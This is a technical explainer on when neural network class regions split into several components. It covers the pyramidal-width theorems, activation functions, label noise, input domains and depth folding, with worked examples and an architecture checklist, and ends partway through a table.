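# Disconnected class regions in classifiers: causes, tests, and consequences for robustness and explanation

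## What a class region is, and when it has several components

A classifier is a function that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. The input may be a photograph, a row of medical measurements or any other array of numbers, and the class may be "cat", "abnormal" or "digit 7". The classifier therefore divides the space of all inputs into regions, one per class, much as a political map divides land among countries. These are called class regions or, in the textbook *Deep Learning* (Bishop and Bishop, 2024), decision regions.

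A class region is the set of inputs that a classifier assigns to one class. It need not be contiguous, as Shimodaira (2020) points out in *Discriminant Functions*, a set of university lecture notes. The number of separate pieces affects how to interpret an attack on the classifier, what a confidence threshold does, and which explanations of a decision make sense. Mathematical results allow a deep neural network to split one class into a very large number of pieces. But when Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, searched a trained image classifier for paths that stayed within a class region and connected two of its images, they found one for every pair they tried.

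### Scores, regions and components

Most classifiers work by scoring. For an input x made of d numbers, the classifier computes one score per class, f₁(x), …, fₘ(x), and the highest-score rule picks the class with the largest. If a photograph scores 4.1 for "cat", 2.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "lorry", the prediction is "cat". Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, accordingly define the region of class j as

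C_j = { x : f_j(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k }.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where two classes tie for the highest score. On a line the boundary is a set of points, in a plane it is usually a curve, and in d dimensions it is usually a surface of dimension d − 1.

A region is connected if a continuous path within it joins any two of its points. Otherwise it is disconnected and consists of several components, which are the largest parts within which any two points are joined by a path. Topologists call the number of components the zeroth Betti number, β₀. In *When Can Neural Networks Learn Connected Decision Regions?*, Le and Phung (2019) prove that if a curve joins two points in an open region, a finite chain of straight segments can also join them. A region is open if every point has a little room around it, as in the regions above when the scores are continuous. A connected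 region is also simply connected if every closed loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. A solid disc is simply connected, but a ring is not, because a loop around the hole can't shrink to a point without crossing the hole.

In a feedforward neural network the scores come out of a stack of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function. The width of a layer is its number of units, and the depth of the network is its number of layers after the input. A network that reads images of 28 × 28 pixels, passes them through 200 hidden units and produces ten scores has input dimension d = 784, one hidden layer of width 200, and depth 2. Three activation functions recur in this subject:

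- ReLU, max{0, t}, whose graph is flat and then climbs like a ramp
- leaky ReLU, max{αt, t} with α between 0 and 1, whose graph climbs gently and then steeply
- sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1.

### What simple classifiers can do

A linear classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Its class regions never have more than one component, which Bishop proves in *Linear Models for Classification* as follows. Let x_A and x_B be two points in the region of class k, and let x̂ = λx_A + (1 − λ)x_B be any point on the segment between them, with λ between 0 and 1. Because the scores are linear, f_k(x̂) = λf_k(x_A) + (1 − λ)f_k(x_B), and the same formula holds for every other class. Class k has the highest score at both x_A and x_B, so it also has the highest score at x̂. The region therefore contains the whole segment, which means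 it is convex and has one component.

Decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules divide input space into pieces, each with a single label. A decision tree applies a sequence of yes-or-no tests, each to a single feature ("is the temperature above 38?"), so each leaf corresponds to a box in input space. A nearest-neighbour rule copies the label of the closest training example, so each example has a cell around it. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) count L pieces for a tree with L leaves, n for a nearest-neighbour rule with n training examples, and up to L^T for an ensemble of T trees with L leaves each, so three trees with ten leaves each can produce 1,000 pieces. A class region is the union of all the pieces with its label. Two boxes with the same label belong to one component if they share a side, and to different components if another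 class completely separates them. The number of pieces is therefore only an upper limit on the number of components, and often a very loose one.

### A measurement that can be too low or too high

Suppose a laboratory value x lies between 0 and 10 and counts as abnormal when it is below 3 or above 7. The class "abnormal" then occupies two intervals. Any path from 2 to 8 passes through 5, which is normal, so the class has two components.

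Suppose all values of x between 0 and 10 are equally common. A classifier with cut-offs at both 3 and 7 makes no errors. A classifier whose abnormality score only rises with x, and which reports "abnormal" once the score passes a threshold, cannot match this. Whatever the formula for the score, its abnormal region is everything above a single value c. The best choice is c = 7, which misses every value below 3 and so gets 30% of inputs wrong. Setting c = 3 gets 70% wrong, and calling everything abnormal gets 40% wrong. If the score only falls with x, the best classifier misses every value above 7 and also gets 30% wrong. More training data would not help in either case. Applying a sigmoid to the score would not help either, because a sigmoid is an increasing function and so doesn't change whether the score rises or falls with x.

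A score that falls and then rises, such as |x − 5|, can produce a disconnected region. Against a constant score of 2 for "normal", it is higher when x is below 3 or above 7. Two hidden ReLU units are enough to compute this score, because ReLU(x − 5) + ReLU(5 − x) = |x − 5|. One is too few, because its output can only rise or only fall. This is a small case of a general limit that Nguyen and colleagues proved. With leaky ReLU and similar activation functions, a network generally needs a layer wider than its input dimension to produce a disconnected region.

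Real classes overlap, so no cut-off separates them without error. Shimodaira shows that the rule with the fewest errors, called the Bayes optimal classifier, assigns each input x its most probable class. This is because the probability of a correct answer is a sum over all inputs, and each x contributes only the probability of the class that the rule assigns to it. In the laboratory example, this classifier's abnormal region has two components whenever "abnormal" is the more probable class at both ends of the scale and the less probable one in the middle.

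Haemoglobin in pregnancy is a real example, since both low and high levels are associated with low birth weight and preterm delivery. In *Generalization of the Receiver-Operating Characteristic Curve to Determine the Normal Hemoglobin Range*, Alavi Majd, Baghestani and colleagues (2014) argue that researchers should choose the two cut-offs together. A single upper cut-off counts women with dangerously low values as healthy, which distorts the estimate of how well the cut-off works. In their simulation with 100 samples, a jointly chosen pair of cut-offs flagged 85% of the patients and cleared 94% of the healthy, compared with 51% and 64.5% for a single cut-off at the true upper limit. In their data on 600 women in Tehran, 76.2% of the women who went on to have a complication fell outside the best range, 10 to 12.4 grams per decilitre, but so did more than half of the healthy women. Haemoglobin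 alone is therefore a weak predictor, but a rule based on it still needs two cut-offs.

### Needed and spurious components

The two abnormal intervals are needed components because the class has two kinds of members, and the best possible classifier would also keep them apart. Other components are spurious, meaning they come from the data or the training rather than from the class.

But a class with several kinds of member does not always need several components. Nguyen and colleagues give an example in the plane, with a block of red points between two blocks of blue points. Within the horizontal strip that holds the data, the best classifier has two blue components. There are no data above or below the strip, so a classifier can label those areas blue without losing accuracy, which joins the two components into one region around the red block. The network that Nguyen and colleagues trained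 on such data did have connected class regions. A region cannot go around a block on a line, but it has plenty of room to do so in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it is risky to infer the number of components from the number of subtypes in a class.

Label noise is a common source of spurious components. A classifier flexible enough to fit every training example also fits the mislabelled ones. *Fit without fear* (2021) compares the result to raisin bread, with a small region of the wrong class around each noisy example. In the laboratory example, suppose someone has recorded a normal value of 5 as abnormal, and the nearest other examples, at 4.8 and 5.2, are correctly labelled normal. A nearest-neighbour rule then classifies everything between 4.9 and 5.1 as abnormal, which gives the abnormal class a third component. Using the majority label of the three nearest examples removes this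 component.

Such a basin can still do less harm than noise does to a linear classifier. *Explaining the Success of AdaBoost and Random Forests as Interpolating Classifiers* (2015) makes this comparison with logistic regression, in which one noisy example shifts the entire boundary. The flexible classifier confines its mistake to a small area, so having more components does not by itself mean that a classifier is less accurate.

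Overfitting can fragment class regions more widely. Somepalli et al. (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, compared networks of different widths and found the most fragmentation near the interpolation threshold, where a network has just enough capacity to fit all its training data. The small regions there were also not reproducible. Very narrow and very wide networks had relatively few regions, and these were largely reproducible. This suggests retraining the model as a simple check, since a component that disappears was probably not needed.

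A class region can also gain components where there is no training data, because the classifier must still assign a class there. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) trained two classifiers on a two-dimensional version of a small flower dataset. A random forest, which is an ensemble of decision trees, left a small square of one class deep inside the region of another. A support vector classifier assigned a corner far from the training data to a class with no examples there. Both had 78% test accuracy. On a second dataset, a forest of only three trees reached 98% and still had a pocket containing no training example of its class. Test accuracy is a poor way to detect such pockets because test examples rarely fall in them.

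A small component around a single training example is hard to interpret. The example may be mislabelled, or it may be the only record of a rare subtype, and the geometry is the same in both cases. To tell which, somebody has to look at the example or collect more data near it.

### The count depends on which inputs are allowed

A count of a class region's components is incomplete unless it specifies the input domain, the set of inputs under consideration. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines a range of discrete or continuous values for each feature, and defines a class region as a subset of the space that those ranges span.

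The number of components in a class region can depend on which inputs are allowed. For example, a classifier for two-pixel images might assign a class wherever the first pixel's brightness p is below 0.2 or above 0.8, or the second pixel's brightness q is above 1.5. Over all pairs of real numbers, this region has one component, since the path from (0.1, 0.5) through (0.1, 2) and (0.9, 2) to (0.9, 0.5) stays inside it and connects the low-p and high-p parts. In valid images, however, brightness lies between 0 and 1, so no such path exists and the region has two components. Restricting the domain can also lower the count, because a component made up entirely of invalid inputs is removed.

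Published results use different domains, and some don't state which one they use. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (Swaminathan and Akgün, 2026) takes all real-valued arrays as its domain and states that images along its paths may leave the valid pixel range. The width theorem of Nguyen and colleagues also concerns all real vectors, so neither result settles whether a region is connected among valid images. Pixels in stored images take only whole values from 0 to 255, so no continuous path joins two different images, and anyone testing for connectedness must first choose a permitted step, such as changing one pixel by one grey level. People usually care about the even narrower domain of realistic images, which nobody has a formula for.

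### Three questions that are easy to confuse

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that the classifier gives it a wrong class, for instance a photograph of a dog that becomes "ostrich" after a change too small to see. Yang and colleagues measure the exposure of an input x by its robustness radius, the length of the smallest change that alters the predicted class. This is the distance from x to the decision boundary. It is a separate matter from the number of components, and so is the curvature of the boundary, that is, how sharply it bends. Four regions in the plane, each with one input inside, show how freely the three vary:

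| Class region | Input | Components | Distance to boundary | Curvature of boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| everything right of x₁ = 0 | (0.01, 0) | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| left of x₁ = −1 and right of x₁ = 1 | (5, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| a disc of radius 1 | its centre | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| two separate discs of radius 0.1 | one of the centres | 2 | 0.1 | 10 |

The first region is connected and has a flat boundary, but its input is still the closest of the four to the edge. Swaminathan and Akgün make the same point about image classifiers, whose boundaries can run close to natural images even when the region on the other side is connected. Fawzi and colleagues therefore tested connectedness by searching for paths, and separately measured the boundary's distance and curvature near each image. A successful attack on an image proves that the boundary is near that image, but the altered image may well lie in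 the same large component as ordinary members of its new class.

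## Checking whether the architecture allows disconnected regions: width and activation

Some combinations of layer widths and activation function guarantee that each class region is connected, whatever the weights. It therefore makes sense to check the widths and activation before searching a trained model for paths. A network without this guarantee may have connected or disconnected class regions.

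### The theorem for pyramidal networks

Nguyen and colleagues proved that every class region of a feedforward network is connected if the network meets three conditions:

- The first hidden layer has at most d units, and no later hidden layer has more units than the one before it. Such a network is pyramidal.
- The weight matrix of every hidden layer has full rank. In a pyramidal network this means that no unit's weighted sum is a combination of the weighted sums of the other units in its layer.
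- The activation function is continuous, strictly increasing and takes every real value. Leaky ReLU qualifies. ReLU does not, because it is flat below zero, and neither does sigmoid, because its values stay between 0 and 1.

The output layer is exempt from all three, so the number of classes doesn't matter. It also doesn't matter whether the weights came from training. Convolutional layers count as ordinary layers here, since a convolution is a weighted sum in which many weights are zero and others repeat. The input domain is all real vectors.

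The proof runs backwards, from the scores to the inputs. Let y be the list of values in the last hidden layer. Class j scores higher than class k when

(w_j − w_k) · y > b_k − b_j,

where w and b are the weights and constants of the two output units. This inequality picks out a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat wall. Class j wins when the inequality holds for every other class k, so the winning values of y form an intersection of half-spaces. An intersection of half-spaces is convex, and a convex set is connected.

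The next step is to map this set back through the activation function. A strictly increasing function that takes every real value has a continuous inverse. Continuous functions map paths to paths, so the set remains connected.

The second step takes the set back through the weighted sums. The layer has n units and the layer before it has m, where m is at least n. Because the weights have full rank, every list of n sums comes from some list of m values. The lists that give the same sums form a flat set, which is a point if m = n, a line if m = n + 1, and so on. These flat sets are all parallel, so going back through the layer stretches the set along m − n extra directions, as a disc stretches into a cylinder. Any two points of the cylinder can be joined by a path that runs within a copy of the disc and then parallel to the axis, so the stretched set is connected. It is also open, so the same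 two steps work for each earlier layer, back to the input.

*Topological properties of basins of attraction* (2020) gives another proof that also works backwards through the layers. It assumes an increasing activation function but omits the word "strictly".

The laboratory example shows where the proof fails for a wider layer. There d = 1, and the class "abnormal" lies below 3 and above 7. Two leaky ReLU units can compute max{α(x − 5), x − 5} and max{α(5 − x), 5 − x}. As x varies, the pair of outputs traces a bent line in the plane, with its corner at x = 5. Their sum is (1 − α)|x − 5|. The half-plane where this sum exceeds 2(1 − α) is connected, but the bent line enters it at both ends, once for x below 3 and once for x above 7. Most points of the half-plane, including those that would join the two ends, don't correspond to any input. This can't happen in a pyramidal network, because every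 point of every hidden layer corresponds to some input.

### Networks with one hidden layer

With a single hidden layer of at most d units and full-rank weights, the activation function no longer has to take every real value. Nguyen and colleagues prove that being continuous and strictly increasing is enough. This condition covers sigmoid, tanh (an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1), softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), and ELU (which follows ReLU above zero and levels off at a negative value below it). The outputs of such a layer fill a box, possibly with infinitely long sides. The box and the winning set are both convex, so their intersection is convex too. From there the backward steps are the same as before.

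Le and Phung add ReLU to the list. The outputs of a ReLU layer fill the region where no coordinate is negative, which is also convex. ReLU can't be undone, because it sends every negative value to zero, but raising a negative value to zero doesn't change the layer's output. A path can therefore first raise all negative values to zero, then move through non-negative values, and lower values again at the end.

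The image network described earlier, with 784 inputs and 200 hidden units, therefore has ten connected class regions with any of these activation functions, provided its weight matrix has full rank.

Work on width limits began with threshold units, which output 1 when their weighted sum passes a cut-off and 0 otherwise. Researchers had observed that networks with one hidden layer formed connected regions, either convex or non-convex. Makhoul, El-Jaroudi and Schwartz showed, first in a 1989 conference paper and then in *Partitioning capabilities of two-layer neural networks* (1991), that such networks can also form very many disconnected regions. Nguyen and colleagues credit them with showing that this requires at least d + 1 units in the first layer.

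Makhoul and colleagues explain the effect with what they call virtual cells. Each threshold unit is a flat wall through input space, and the walls cut the space into cells, each with its own code of zeros and ones. A virtual cell is then a code that no input produces. In the laboratory example, let u be 1 when x is above 3 and v be 1 when x is above 7, and call a value abnormal when 1 − 2u + 2v is positive. Three codes occur:

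| x | u, v | 1 − 2u + 2v | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 3 | 0, 0 | 1 | abnormal |
| above 3, up to 7 | 1, 0 | −1 | normal |
| above 7 | 1, 1 | 1 | abnormal |

The missing code is 0, 1, because no number is both at most 3 and above 7. It would count as abnormal, with a value of 3, and it would link the two abnormal codes, since each differs from it in one digit. If the walls have no special alignment, such as two being parallel, d walls produce every possible code and d + 1 walls leave out exactly one.

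### What happens when a condition fails

The width condition requires that no hidden layer be wider than the input and that widths never increase from one layer to the next, as *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) correctly states. The second requirement is easy to forget. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) omits it, stating only that a disconnected region requires at least one layer wider than the input.

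The difference matters in a small network from Nguyen and colleagues. The network has two inputs, two classes, and two hidden layers, the first with one unit and the second with two. Its activation function is leaky ReLU with α = 0.5, which halves negative numbers and leaves other numbers unchanged. The unit in the first layer applies this function to x₁ + x₂, giving h. The units in the second layer apply it to h and to −h, giving a₁ and a₂. The scores are 2a₁ + 3a₂ for class 1 and a₁ + 2a₂ + 1 for class 2.

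| Input | x₁ + x₂ | h | a₁, a₂ | Scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 4, −2 | 2 and 1 | class 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 and 1 | class 2 |
| (−3, −3) | −6 | −3 | −1.5, 3 | 6 and 5.5 | class 1 |

Class 1 wins when a₁ + a₂ is greater than 1. Since a₁ + a₂ = 0.5|h|, this happens when h is above 2 or below −2, which means x₁ + x₂ is above 2 or below −4. These are two separate half-planes. (The paper prints "and" instead of "or", but no input satisfies both inequalities.) No layer is wider than the input, every matrix has full rank, and the activation function qualifies. The only condition the network breaks is that width must not increase from one layer to the next, since it goes from one unit to two. The first layer reduces the input to a single number, so the two-unit layer after it is wider than the data it receives.

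The rank condition rules out the same loss of dimensions in a layer that is wide enough. For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two leaky ReLU units with α = 0.5, whose weighted sums are x₁ − 1 and −x₁ − 1. Neither sum uses x₂, so the weight matrix has rank one. If the score for "blue" is the sum of the two outputs and the score for "red" is −0.75, blue wins wherever x₁ is above 1.5 or below −1.5, so its region has two components. This example is a slight variant of one by Nguyen and colleagues, who point out that training is very unlikely to end in such a matrix. Low-rank matrices make up a vanishing share of all matrices, and randomness in the data and training moves the weights away from them. The network they trained on the red and blue blocks described earlier had full rank.

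However, the theorem guarantees little in practice when a matrix only just has full rank. If we add 0.001x₂ to both weighted sums in the example, the theorem applies and the blue region must be connected. But the two sides join only where x₂ is above 250. If the data have x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, the blue region is still in two pieces within that range. The theorem may also stop applying when a network is compressed, because removing a unit from the first layer of a constant-width network leaves the next layer wider than the first, as in the network with one and two hidden units.

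### ReLU and sigmoid in deeper networks

A third example from Nguyen and colleagues has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, full-rank weights and ReLU. Let u₁ = max{0, x₁} and u₂ = max{0, x₂} be the outputs of the first layer. Up to a positive factor, the score of class 1 minus the score of class 2 is

1 − u₁ − u₂ + 3·max{0, u₂ − u₁ − 3}.

This is 1 at (0, 0) and 12 at (0, 10), so the prediction is class 1 at both points. On the line x₂ = 3 it is −2 − u₁, which is negative for every value of x₁. That line separates the two points, so no path within class 1 joins them.

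This happens because ReLU sends all negative values to zero. If we replace it with leaky ReLU with α = 0.1 and keep the same weights, the path from (0, 0) to (−20, 0), then to (−20, 10) and finally to (0, 10), stays in class 1. Leaky ReLU turns x₁ = −20 into −2, which makes u₂ − u₁ large enough to favour class 1 by the time x₂ reaches 3. ReLU turns −20 into 0, so the ReLU network gives a point at x₁ = −20 the same output as the point at x₁ = 0 with the same x₂.

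Nguyen and colleagues left open whether deep pyramidal networks with sigmoid, softplus or ELU always have connected regions. They do not. For sigmoid, let the first layer compute s₁ = sigmoid(x₁) and s₂ = sigmoid(x₂), and let the second compute

p = sigmoid(20s₁ + s₂ − 13) and q = sigmoid(−20s₁ + s₂ + 7).

Class A has the score p + q, and class B has the constant score 0.5. At (5, 0), p is almost 1, and at (−5, 0), q is almost 1, so class A wins at both points. On the line x₁ = 0, s₁ is 0.5 and both weighted sums are below −2, so p + q is less than 0.24 and class B wins on the whole line. This line separates the two points, so class A is disconnected. Both layers have width 2 and full-rank weights. Tanh is a stretched and shifted sigmoid, so it behaves the same way. Softplus and ELU approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely when the weights are large enough, so the ReLU example can be adapted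 to them.

Le and Phung found extra conditions under which deep pyramidal networks with these activation functions have connected regions. For softplus and ELU, the weights from the second hidden layer on must be non-negative, and each weight matrix must contain a square block whose inverse is also non-negative. Sigmoid and tanh also require a restriction on the remaining columns. A non-negative matrix has a non-negative inverse only if each row and column contains exactly one positive entry. In a network of constant width, each unit would therefore have to depend on only one unit in the previous layer, which ordinary training does not produce.

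Their condition for deep ReLU networks is looser. The weights may be negative, but in each layer a suitable square block of the weight matrix must have an inverse V with no negative entries, and −Vb must also have no negative entries, where b is the layer's list of constants. The ReLU network with the two separated pieces fails this condition because the inverse of its second weight matrix contains the entry −0.71. A trained network with hundreds of units per layer will almost certainly fail it too. These results are useful for designing a network with connected regions, but they seldom apply to an existing one.

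Le and Phung also state a general test based on the scores. They write that a class region is connected if and only if the score vectors the network can produce with that class winning form a connected set. Only one direction always holds. If the set is disconnected, so is the region, because a continuous function maps connected sets to connected sets. But when a layer is wide, the region can be disconnected even if the set is connected. For example, four leaky ReLU units are enough to produce the scores |x₁| + x₂ and x₂ + 1. The first class wins where x₁ is above 1 or below −1, so its region has two components, but its winning score vectors fill a single half-plane. A plot of a network's outputs can therefore reveal a disconnected region but can't rule one out.

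### One unit more than the input

The theorem's width limit is exact. Nguyen and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units on points in a square, where one of the two classes occupied several separate areas. Every trained weight matrix had full rank. A network with two hidden units, the same as the number of inputs, learned little more than a straight dividing line. A network with three produced a disconnected region, and wider networks did so more easily.

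The same holds for any input dimension d. Suppose a hidden layer has d + 1 leaky ReLU units with the weighted sums x₁, −x₁, x₂, …, x_d. Its weight matrix has full rank, and the first two outputs add up to (1 − α)|x₁|. If a class contains the inputs for which this sum exceeds a positive constant, it has two disconnected parts, one with large positive x₁ and the other with large negative x₁.

With enough layers, a network with d + 1 units per layer can split a class region into disconnected parts. *Implicit Hypersurface Approximation Capacity in Deep ReLU Networks* cites a proof that deep ReLU networks of width d + 1 can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed domain. From that width on, depth limits the number of components.

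### Narrow networks have no enclosed regions

Deep ReLU networks with at most d units per layer can have disconnected class regions. However, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018), in *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, proved that every component of every class region in these networks is unbounded, meaning that it extends to infinity. Their theorem also covers every continuous, strictly monotonic activation function, including sigmoid. It does not require full-rank weights, and the layer widths may go up and down as long as none exceeds d.

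The width in this theorem includes the output layer, so the theorem applies only when there are at most d classes. Some limit of this kind is necessary because, in the plane, even a linear classifier with four classes can have one class whose region is a triangle surrounded by the other three.

The proof starts from the fact that d flat walls can't enclose a point in d dimensions. It takes at least three lines to enclose a point in a plane, and at least four planes in space. With at most d classes, the winning set in the last hidden layer has fewer than d walls, so it contains a ray that extends to infinity. If the activation function is strictly monotonic and the weight matrices are invertible, then no two inputs give the same hidden values, and small neighbourhoods of inputs become small neighbourhoods of hidden values. Beise and colleagues use this to show that a component inside a box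 must reach the surface of the box, however large the box is. With ReLU, a unit's weighted sum may also be zero or negative. Lowering it further then changes nothing in later layers, which also gives a path to infinity. The proof handles non-invertible matrices by replacing them with nearly identical invertible ones.

Other researchers reached similar results independently. *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* (2018) proves that deep, narrow networks can only approximate functions whose level sets have no bounded pieces. A level set contains all the inputs at which a function takes one particular value, like the contour lines at one height on a map. These networks therefore cannot approximate a hill with closed contour lines. In *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements*, Grigsby and Lindsey (2020) reproved the result for ReLU and studied the effect of adding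 one more unit. If a network has a single output, one hidden layer of d + 1 ReLU units and a typical choice of weights and threshold, each of its two class regions has at most one bounded component. *Data Topology-Dependent Upper Bounds of Neural Network Widths* (2023) finds that d + 1 is also the smallest number of hidden ReLU units with which a two-layer network can mark out a simplex (a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in space).

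The small pockets that label noise can cause are bounded components, so a ReLU network with at most d units in every layer and at most d classes cannot have them. It could still fit a mislabelled example, but only with a region that extends to infinity in some direction.

Beise and colleagues tested the width limit on two spheres, one inside the other, with a class on each, so a perfect classifier must enclose the inner sphere. They trained ReLU networks with 1, 2 or 10 fully connected layers in d = 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions, with either d or d + 1 units per layer, and repeated each of the 24 settings 100 times. No network of width d reached 100% accuracy on the test points. Some networks of width d + 1 did, although none did in certain settings with 8 and 20 dimensions. By the theorem, a suitable network exists, but training may not find it.

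Their results on real images were different. Networks with far fewer units per layer than the 784 input pixels classified every training image correctly on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing pictures) and a collection of handwritten letters. Beise and colleagues suggest that the relevant width limit may be the dimension of the data themselves, which is usually much lower than the number of pixels. Nguyen and colleagues advise making at least one layer wider than the input, because the best possible class regions are probably disconnected. They use rotated digits to argue that forcing regions to be connected can allow adversarial examples. If accuracy is the only concern, the experiments on real images give little reason to follow this advice.

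### Valid inputs only

All of these guarantees concern the whole of real space. Beise and colleagues give a network that shows how little they may say about a bounded domain. It has two inputs between −1 and 1 and one hidden layer of two ReLU units. A class wins when

½·max{0, x₁ + x₂ + 2} − 2·max{0, x₂ − x₁ − 1} − ¼

is negative. This is the case at (−1, −1), where the value is −0.25, and at (−1, 1), where it is −1.25. But the value is positive everywhere on the segment from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which cuts one corner off the square. Within the square, the class therefore has two components. Over the whole plane it has one, as Le and Phung's theorem for a single ReLU layer requires. The connecting path goes left to x₁ = −2, up, and back again.

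For pixels, such a detour leaves the valid range, as in the earlier two-pixel example. The theorem on unbounded components still partly applies to a box. A path to infinity has to leave the box, so every component inside it touches the surface, where at least one pixel has its lowest or highest permitted value.

| Hidden layers | Activation function | Other conditions | What follows over all real inputs | Source |
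|---|---|---|---|---|
| one, at most d units | continuous and strictly increasing | full rank | connected | Nguyen and colleagues |
| one, at most d units | ReLU | full rank | connected | Le and Phung |
| several, pyramidal | as above, and takes every real value | full rank | connected | Nguyen and colleagues |
| several, pyramidal | ReLU | full rank and conditions on signs | connected | Le and Phung |
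| any number, at most d units each | continuous and strictly monotonic, or ReLU | at most d classes | every component unbounded | Beise and colleagues |

### Applying the check to real models

Most modern image classifiers fail the width condition at the first layer. ResNet-50, a widely used network, takes colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, so d = 150,528. Its first layer applies 64 filters at 112 × 112 positions, which gives 802,816 units, about 5.3 times as many. In general, a convolution multiplies the number of units by the ratio of output channels to input channels and divides it by the square of the stride, the step between filter positions. For ResNet-50 that is 64/3 divided by 4. A convolution with a stride of one therefore widens the network whenever it has more output channels than input channels.

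CaffeNet, the network in which Fawzi and colleagues found paths between images of the same class, also has a first layer wider than its input, with 290,400 units for 154,587 inputs. Its architecture therefore allows disconnected regions, so the theorem can't explain why their searches succeeded. Swaminathan and Akgün likewise say that results on width limit what a network can represent but do not establish that the regions of the classifiers they tested are simply connected.

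Besides width, the type of layer can keep the theorems from applying. They cover layers that compute fixed weighted sums and then apply one function to each unit separately, which several common components do not do.

A residual link adds a layer's input to its output. In one dimension, a block with a single hidden ReLU unit can compute t − 2·max{0, t}, which equals −|t|. With t = x − 5, this function rises until x = 5 and then falls, so a threshold at −2 separates the laboratory values below 3 and above 7 from those in between, although no layer has more than one unit. The link carries t past the hidden unit, so the block can do what would otherwise require a wider layer. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) proves that a long enough chain of such blocks, each with one hidden unit, can approximate any integrable function of d variables, for any d. Without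 the links, a ReLU network with at most d units per layer can't do this, because the set on which its output is positive has either zero or infinite volume.

Attention, the main operation in transformers, computes weighted sums whose weights depend on the input. This multiplies inputs by one another, and even the product x·x exceeds 4 on two separate intervals. Counting units is not enough to establish that the theorem applies. The image transformer ViT-Base cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches and represents each with 768 numbers, for a total of 150,528, which equals the number of inputs. The theorem still doesn't apply, because the network also has attention, residual links, and layers four times as wide.

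After training, batch normalisation multiplies each unit's value by a fixed number and adds another. This can be absorbed into the weights and doesn't affect the backward proof unless a multiplier is zero. Layer normalisation rescales the values in a layer by their own mean and spread, which differ from input to input. Its outputs can't fill the whole space, so the proof doesn't apply.

A modern network's activation function can also allow disconnected regions. GELU, the usual choice in transformers, is not increasing everywhere. It dips to about −0.17 for inputs just below zero and returns towards zero as the input becomes more negative. A single GELU unit with one input therefore exceeds −0.1 in two separate regions, below about −1.5 and above about −0.25.

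The theorem applies to some small models, such as a digit classifier with 784 inputs, fully connected hidden layers of 512 and 256 leaky ReLU units, and ten classes. If the hidden units are ReLU instead, the only remaining guarantee is that the components of each class region are unbounded.

### Checklist

1. Write down the input dimension d and the number of units in each hidden layer. For a convolutional layer, multiply height, width and channels.
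2. Look for residual links, attention, layer normalisation and max-pooling. If the network has any of these, the theorems do not apply, and only tests on the trained model can help. Average pooling and batch normalisation count as part of the weights.
3. Compare each hidden layer with the one before it, starting from d. If any layer is wider than its predecessor, the architecture allows disconnected regions.
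4. Check the activation function. Leaky ReLU is safe at any depth. ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, softplus and ELU are safe with one hidden layer, but not in general with more.
5. Compute the singular values of each hidden layer's weight matrix, which measure how strongly it passes on each direction. If the smallest is zero, the matrix lacks full rank. If it is merely close to zero, the connection may lie far from any data.
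6. If the widths rise and fall but never exceed d, and there are at most d classes, rule out bounded components for ReLU and for strictly monotonic activation functions.
7. State the input domain, because the guarantees of connectedness hold only over all real vectors.

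## Estimating how many components depth can produce

A network that does not meet the width conditions may split a class region into two components or millions. The maximum number depends mainly on the network's depth. Widening a single hidden layer raises this maximum slowly, whereas each additional layer can multiply it.

### Folding

The score |x − 5| from the laboratory example turns both 2 and 8 into 3, in effect folding the scale at 5. One cut-off on the folded scale therefore becomes two on the original scale. Later layers receive the same number for 2 and 8, so whatever they do to one half of the scale they also do to the other.

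Each fold doubles the number of copies. Folding a strip in half ten times, punching one hole through the stack and unfolding it leaves 1,024 holes.

In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), Montúfar and colleagues used folding to show that deep ReLU networks can have exponentially many linear pieces. A linear piece is a convex part of the input space on which the network computes a single affine function (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant). They also point out that folding makes a function rigid, because the copies repeat the same pattern. A small network can therefore produce hundreds of components, but it can't place each one freely.

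### Ten layers compared with one

The standard example is the tent map, which two ReLU units can compute:

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2).

As x goes from 0 to 1, T(x) rises from 0 to 1 at the midpoint, then falls back to 0. T therefore folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. In a network with ten hidden layers of two units each, every layer can apply T to the previous layer's result. The smallest width at which Nguyen and colleagues obtained disconnected regions is one more than the input dimension, which is two units here.

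Applying T twice gives two peaks. As x goes from 0 to 1/2, T(x) rises from 0 to 1, so T(T(x)) traces the whole tent. As x goes from 1/2 to 1, T(x) falls back to 0, so T(T(x)) traces the tent in reverse. Each further layer doubles the number of peaks in the same way, as Telgarsky proved for a wider family of triangular functions in *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). After k layers, the output has 2^(k−1) peaks of height 1 and drops to 0 between them.

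If a class consists of all inputs with an output above 1/2, it has one interval around each peak and no others, because the output is never positive for x below 0 or above 1.

| Hidden layers | Hidden units | Intervals in the class | Width of each interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1/4 |
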